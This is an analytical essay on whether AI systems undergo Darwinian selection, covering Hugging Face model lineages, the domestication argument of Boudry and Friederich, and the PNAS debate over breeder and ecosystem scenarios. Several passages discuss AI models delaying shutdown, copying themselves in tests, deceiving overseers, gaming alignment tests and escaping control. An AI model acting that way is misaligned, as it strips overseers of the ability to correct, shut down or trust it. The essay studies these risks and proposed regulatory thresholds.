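The experiments apply to AI products only to the extent that people and machines copy, change and discard those products in similar ways. In Avida, the individuals are easy to identify because each program occupies its own cell. Researchers who apply evolutionary theory to AI have treated several different units as the individuals.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a whole trained model as the organism. Developers copy it, modify it, abandon it or distill it into a successor by training a new model on its output. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* instead defines an individual as enough computing power to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several individuals. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Eric Drexler argues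 that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures, training procedures and datasets, and that developers don't optimize any system for its own survival. A single product may combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop.

What we should expect depends on whether we treat a model's weights or its training recipe as the unit of selection. Suppose a company shuts down all 10,000 running copies of a model and trains a successor with the same recipe and data. The recipe has reproduced even though the old weights are extinct. A habit that came from the data will probably reappear in the successor, but one peculiar to the old weights will vanish. A model that delayed its own shutdown would keep its weights in use longer without helping its recipe spread.

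The main differences from the experiments are as follows:

| | Tierra | Avida with task rewards | Deployed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes on | Machine instructions | Machine instructions | Weights, prompts, code, data and designs |
| What makes the copies | The program's own code or a neighbor's | The program's own code | Developers and users |
| What earns more copies | Copying quickly and avoiding errors | Copying quickly and performing chosen tasks | Pleasing customers, scoring well on tests and costing little |
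| Where changes come from | Random errors | Random errors | Mostly deliberate changes by developers |
| What removes a variant | The reaper | A new copy that takes its cell | Developers withdraw it, or users stop running it |
| Whom a variant meets | Nearby programs | Few others, unless experimenters allow it | Mostly users, but also other agents |

### Family trees of open models

The most detailed record of copying among real models comes from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analyzed the 1.86 million models on the platform. Many were made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular use, and their pages often name the parent model.

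Some models have far more descendants than others. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over several generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, 13 were compressed versions and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the fine-tuned models had offspring, and one had many more than the other.

AI models also inherit traits, but in a different pattern from organisms in Avida. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its license, languages and task. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

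This pattern evidently arises because developers who fine-tune a model tend to make similar changes. Random mutation would instead make siblings less like each other than like their parent. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each offspring changes ten at random. Each offspring then shares 90 traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81 with each other. If both change the same ten traits in the same way, they still share 90 with the parent but share all 100 with each other.

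Models on Hugging Face also change often from parent to offspring. The license differed in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and the task differed in 23%. By comparison, *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* gives Avida's usual rate as 0.85 mutations per generation in a genome of 100 instructions, so each instruction has less than a 1% chance of changing. The changes on Hugging Face also tended to go in particular directions. Licenses became more permissive, support for many languages gave way to English only, and documentation shrank to about half its length from parent to offspring.

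Laufer and colleagues plausibly suggest that market pressures and developers' habits cause these trends, but they measured changes between parents and offspring, which would appear even if every model had the same number of offspring. To establish that selection favors permissive licenses, researchers would have to show that models with such licenses leave more descendants. The data also cover models' labels, not their behavior, so researchers can't use them to tell whether deceptive or uncooperative models get copied more.

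Unmodified copies of a model are exact, but a new version can inherit from several sources. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes model merging, in which developers average the weights of two or more trained models. Some merged models have topped performance rankings, although Laufer and colleagues found that merging was much rarer than other ways of deriving a model. Models also learn from text that other models wrote. Lo and Zhao call it Lamarckian evolution when a successor inherits improvements that a model or agent learned, whereas an Avida program can't pass on anything it learned.

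*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI systems don't naturally have heritable variation, because training models toward the same objective makes them more alike. The models on Hugging Face vary widely, but that variation comes from people.

Removal works differently too. A new program in Avida usually replaces an old one, whereas an old AI model can stay on a server for years without taking space that new models need. Models compete for use. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* counts AI populations by computing power. By that measure, a model that nobody runs has a population of zero, even if thousands of people have the file.

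### The case that AI is domesticated

In *The Selfish Machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich grant that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this about how it will behave. They rely on what Godfrey-Smith calls Darwinian spaces, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how accurately its members are copied, how small the changes are, and how much an individual's success depends on its own features. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because some spread more than others but their copies don't vary.

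By these standards, AI is far from the typical case. Companies borrow ideas from rivals, so an AI system can inherit features from several lineages. Engineers also make large changes at once and can partly predict the results. But Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to who does the selecting. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI is fully domesticated, because no version of GPT produces its own successor by competing in the wild.

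Domestication can favor unselfish traits. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions midway. They say he uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI evolves, then expects results typical only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants survive. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because Hendrycks also argues that competition leaves the people selecting AI systems with little real choice.

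Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite commercial and national rivalry. Airlines that neglected safety risked losing passengers, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed security failures, contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. These cases show that competition need not erode safety. But passengers care about the safety of their own flight, and a crash is hard to hide. A company that buys an AI agent to negotiate for it may profit when the agent misleads someone else, and the victim may never find out.

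Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI weapons for lethality while controlling every copy, just as people have bred dogs to fight. They also acknowledge that engineers understand neural networks much less well than aircraft, but reply that breeders worked for centuries without understanding genetics. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but people were still directing the selection.

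Their treatment of deception is weaker. They argue that an AI would hide selfish aims from its breeders only if it already had them, so the argument that selection produces selfishness risks being circular. That holds for deliberate scheming, but Ofria's programs in Avida evolved a way past his test without having any aims. Ofria controlled only part of their reproduction, as people do with cats but not with cattle.

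Full control doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the simulated market for arithmetic, the experimenters' software made every copy, yet accuracy still collapsed when the market rewarded only brevity. *The Resource Frame* draws a similar lesson from social media, where companies selected algorithms for engagement and got addiction and polarization. Drexler therefore worries most about AI that becomes very good at pleasing people in ways that harm them, which can happen even under complete domestication.

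### Breeders, ecosystems and the loss of control

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their breeder scenario corresponds to domestication, and their ecosystem scenario to going feral. They agree with Boudry and Friederich that breeding is the less dangerous of the two, but doubt it will stay under control.

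AI researchers already commonly breed systems by evolutionary methods. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists examples from the paper, including systems that evolve better prompts. Another example, AutoML-Zero, rediscovered core ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs from basic mathematical operations. These systems mostly work within limits that developers set.

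Müller and his coauthors worry about which traits breeders select for. Farmers select cows for milk and corn for size, and neither trait helps them escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, thousands of years of breeding have made animals easier to control, but selecting AI for intelligence should make it better at deceiving people and escaping.

How much selecting for capability also selects for skill at evading control depends on how strongly the two traits are correlated. Suppose a company keeps the most capable 10% of its candidate models. If capability follows a bell curve, the chosen models are on average about 1.75 standard deviations more capable than the whole group. If the correlation between capability and skill at evasion is 0.3, they will also be about half a standard deviation better at evasion on average, although nobody selected for it. If the correlation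 is zero, their average skill at evasion will be the same as the whole group's.

Boudry's counterexample in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is chess computers, which decades of selection have made far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. This suggests that strength and difficulty of control are roughly uncorrelated in chess programs. But skill at chess does not help a program avoid being switched off, while an agent that plans, writes software and uses other computers is practicing skills it would need to evade shutdown. Boudry's stronger argument is that being able to escape does not make a system inclined to. Neither side offers measurements of how ability and inclination are linked in current models.

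Müller and his coauthors warn that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. This applies only if the survivors keep copying themselves and pass on the traits that let them escape. If a company finds a misbehaving model and retrains it, no such survivors remain, unless the retraining only teaches the model to hide the problem. The warning therefore matters most for agents that have already escaped, and Boudry accepts it for those agents.

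### Does selfish replication "reliably" produce cheating?

The claim that selfish replication in ecosystems "reliably" leads to cheating and deception comes from the abstract of *Evolvable AI*, which The Living Library reprints. The paper's evidence includes Tierra and Avida, but the wider record of digital evolution is more mixed:

| System | What determined the number of copies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
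| Tierra | Surviving and copying | Parasites typically appeared within a few million steps |
| Stringmol on a grid | Surviving and copying | Parasites appeared almost immediately, and 12 of 20 populations died out |
| Z80 programs that paid for computation | Surviving and copying | Thieves usually remained a minority but spread under one set of rules |
| Simulated animals that could feed others | Surviving and copying | Parents evolved to feed their own young |
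| Avida before 2011 | Copying speed, often with task rewards | No parasites |
| Unrelated robots competing individually | The experimenters' score | Misleading lights in all 20 populations |
| Cloned robots in competing colonies | The experimenters' score | Honest signals in all 20 populations |

Parasites evolved reliably in Tierra and Stringmol, where a program that had lost its copying code could get others to copy it and took less time to copy because it was shorter. This doesn't hold for ecosystems in general. Avida is an awkward example of parasites evolving reliably, because experimenters had to add the parasites that Zaman and colleagues studied, and its task rewards make it partly a breeder scenario.

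The most consistent deception in the table came from a breeder scenario in which a robot could raise its score by misleading unrelated robots. Whether cheating evolves therefore depends less on whether humans control copying than on whether a cheat can reach what others have, whether taking it leads to more copies of the cheat, and whether the victims are relatives.

The claim holds more widely if it covers any replicator that gains at another's expense, since even the Z80 programs that never stole energy would then count. But gaining at another's expense is a much broader category than deception or manipulation. The table also can't be used to estimate how likely selfish traits are to evolve in a new system, because researchers often built these worlds to study conflict or cooperation.

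AI agents with access to the internet, cloud accounts and other programs can reach far more of others' resources than Avida's programs could, though a chatbot that only answers one user at a time can reach very little.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry responded in a Quillette essay in May 2026 and in a shorter PNAS commentary in July. He argued that Müller and his coauthors had overstated how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution.

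One of their examples was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. The agents improve the code they run on, so the process looks like open-ended evolution. Boudry replied that people chose the tests, two sets of programming problems, and that performance on them largely decides which agents have offspring. The agents also don't reproduce outside the experiment.

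They also disagree about open models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and his coauthors think that selection by so many users, hobbyists and competitors looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that most domestication also worked this way, with countless farmers each choosing their own seed or animals. He adds that breeders with different aims should make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type.

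Hugging Face is some reason to doubt that last point. Its developers have very different purposes, yet licenses, languages and documentation still drifted in common directions. Having many breeders therefore doesn't prevent a common trend, and a shared pressure, such as the wish to save money or effort, can outweigh their different aims. These particular drifts aren't evidence about selfishness, however.

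Boudry also argues that deception lowers an AI's fitness, because companies retrain models that deceive, and that models now score better on tests of alignment (how well their behavior matches what people intend). Scores would improve if models were becoming more honest, but they would also improve if companies were selecting models that do well on those particular tests, so the scores alone can't show whether models are becoming more honest.

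If self-copying AIs did escape, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. This is some reassurance, but *The Selfish Machine* itself lists most computer viruses as lacking variation. People write most of the new versions. An AI that could produce its own variants might adapt much faster than these viruses, though defenders would have AI too.

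Replying in the same journal, Müller and colleagues argued that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay regulation when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They also wrote that breeding itself can go wrong, because developers can judge complex AI only by its outward behavior and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a developer who tests a model on 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. If customers then give the model a billion tasks, it will fail about 10,000 times.

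Models have already copied themselves in tests. This shows that they can replicate, but it is not evidence of selection. Müller and colleagues describe the copying as "not yet a consequence of evolution", but consider it alarming because it could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that excessive caution also does harm, citing countries that suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He also notes that breeders have nearly always judged animals by outward traits. That is true, but a breeder who misjudges one dog gets a few bad litters, whereas every copy of a flawed model has the same flaw.

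The two sides disagree less in practice than their exchange suggests, since both would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Müller and his coauthors also suggest that AI may bring a major transition in evolution, comparable to the origin of multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) observes that the trends they cite, such as growing complexity, also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of such a transition.

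### From two scenarios to measurable thresholds

A regulator who wanted to act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems would need to know when a system has moved from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter published in PNAS eight days after the reply to Boudry, proposed assessing five properties:

- whether the system can replicate or start new instances on its own
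- whether prompts, memories, code or other features persist from one version to the next
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting its instructions or merging models
- whether rewards, tests, markets or survival select among the variants
- whether it can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or a cloud account

The Darwin Gödel Machine has persistence, variation and selection, but its agents don't reproduce outside the experiment. Open models on Hugging Face also persist and vary, and some leave many more descendants than others, but people decide to make each new version. An agent that could rent computers, start copies of itself there and give them its revised instructions would come much closer to having all five properties.

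Rana and Singh propose making permission to release a system depend on rules such as no autonomous acquisition of cloud resources, no unsupervised self-deployment, and shutdown tests specified in advance. Despite the letter's title, these are mostly prohibitions, and they give no figure for how much persistence or variation is too much.

One possible measure, borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of new copies that each copy makes without human approval before someone removes it. If 100 agents escape and the average is 0.8, the tenth generation will have about 11 copies. If the average is 1.2, it will have about 619.

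Even if escaped agents make fewer than one copy each on average, some risk remains if the copies can vary. At an average of 0.8, an escaped agent's line produces five agents on average, counting the original, before it dies out, compared with two at an average of 0.5. Each additional copy is another chance for a variant that pushes the average above 1. Regulators would therefore have reason to keep the average well below 1 and to limit how much copies can change.

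Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, merged models and other inherited parts, so others can trace where a trait came from. Current practice on Hugging Face suggests voluntary records would not be enough. Documentation gets shorter from parent model to derived model, about 30% of derived models have pages whose wording indicates they were generated automatically, and developers sometimes replace a license with a more permissive one even where the original terms may forbid it.
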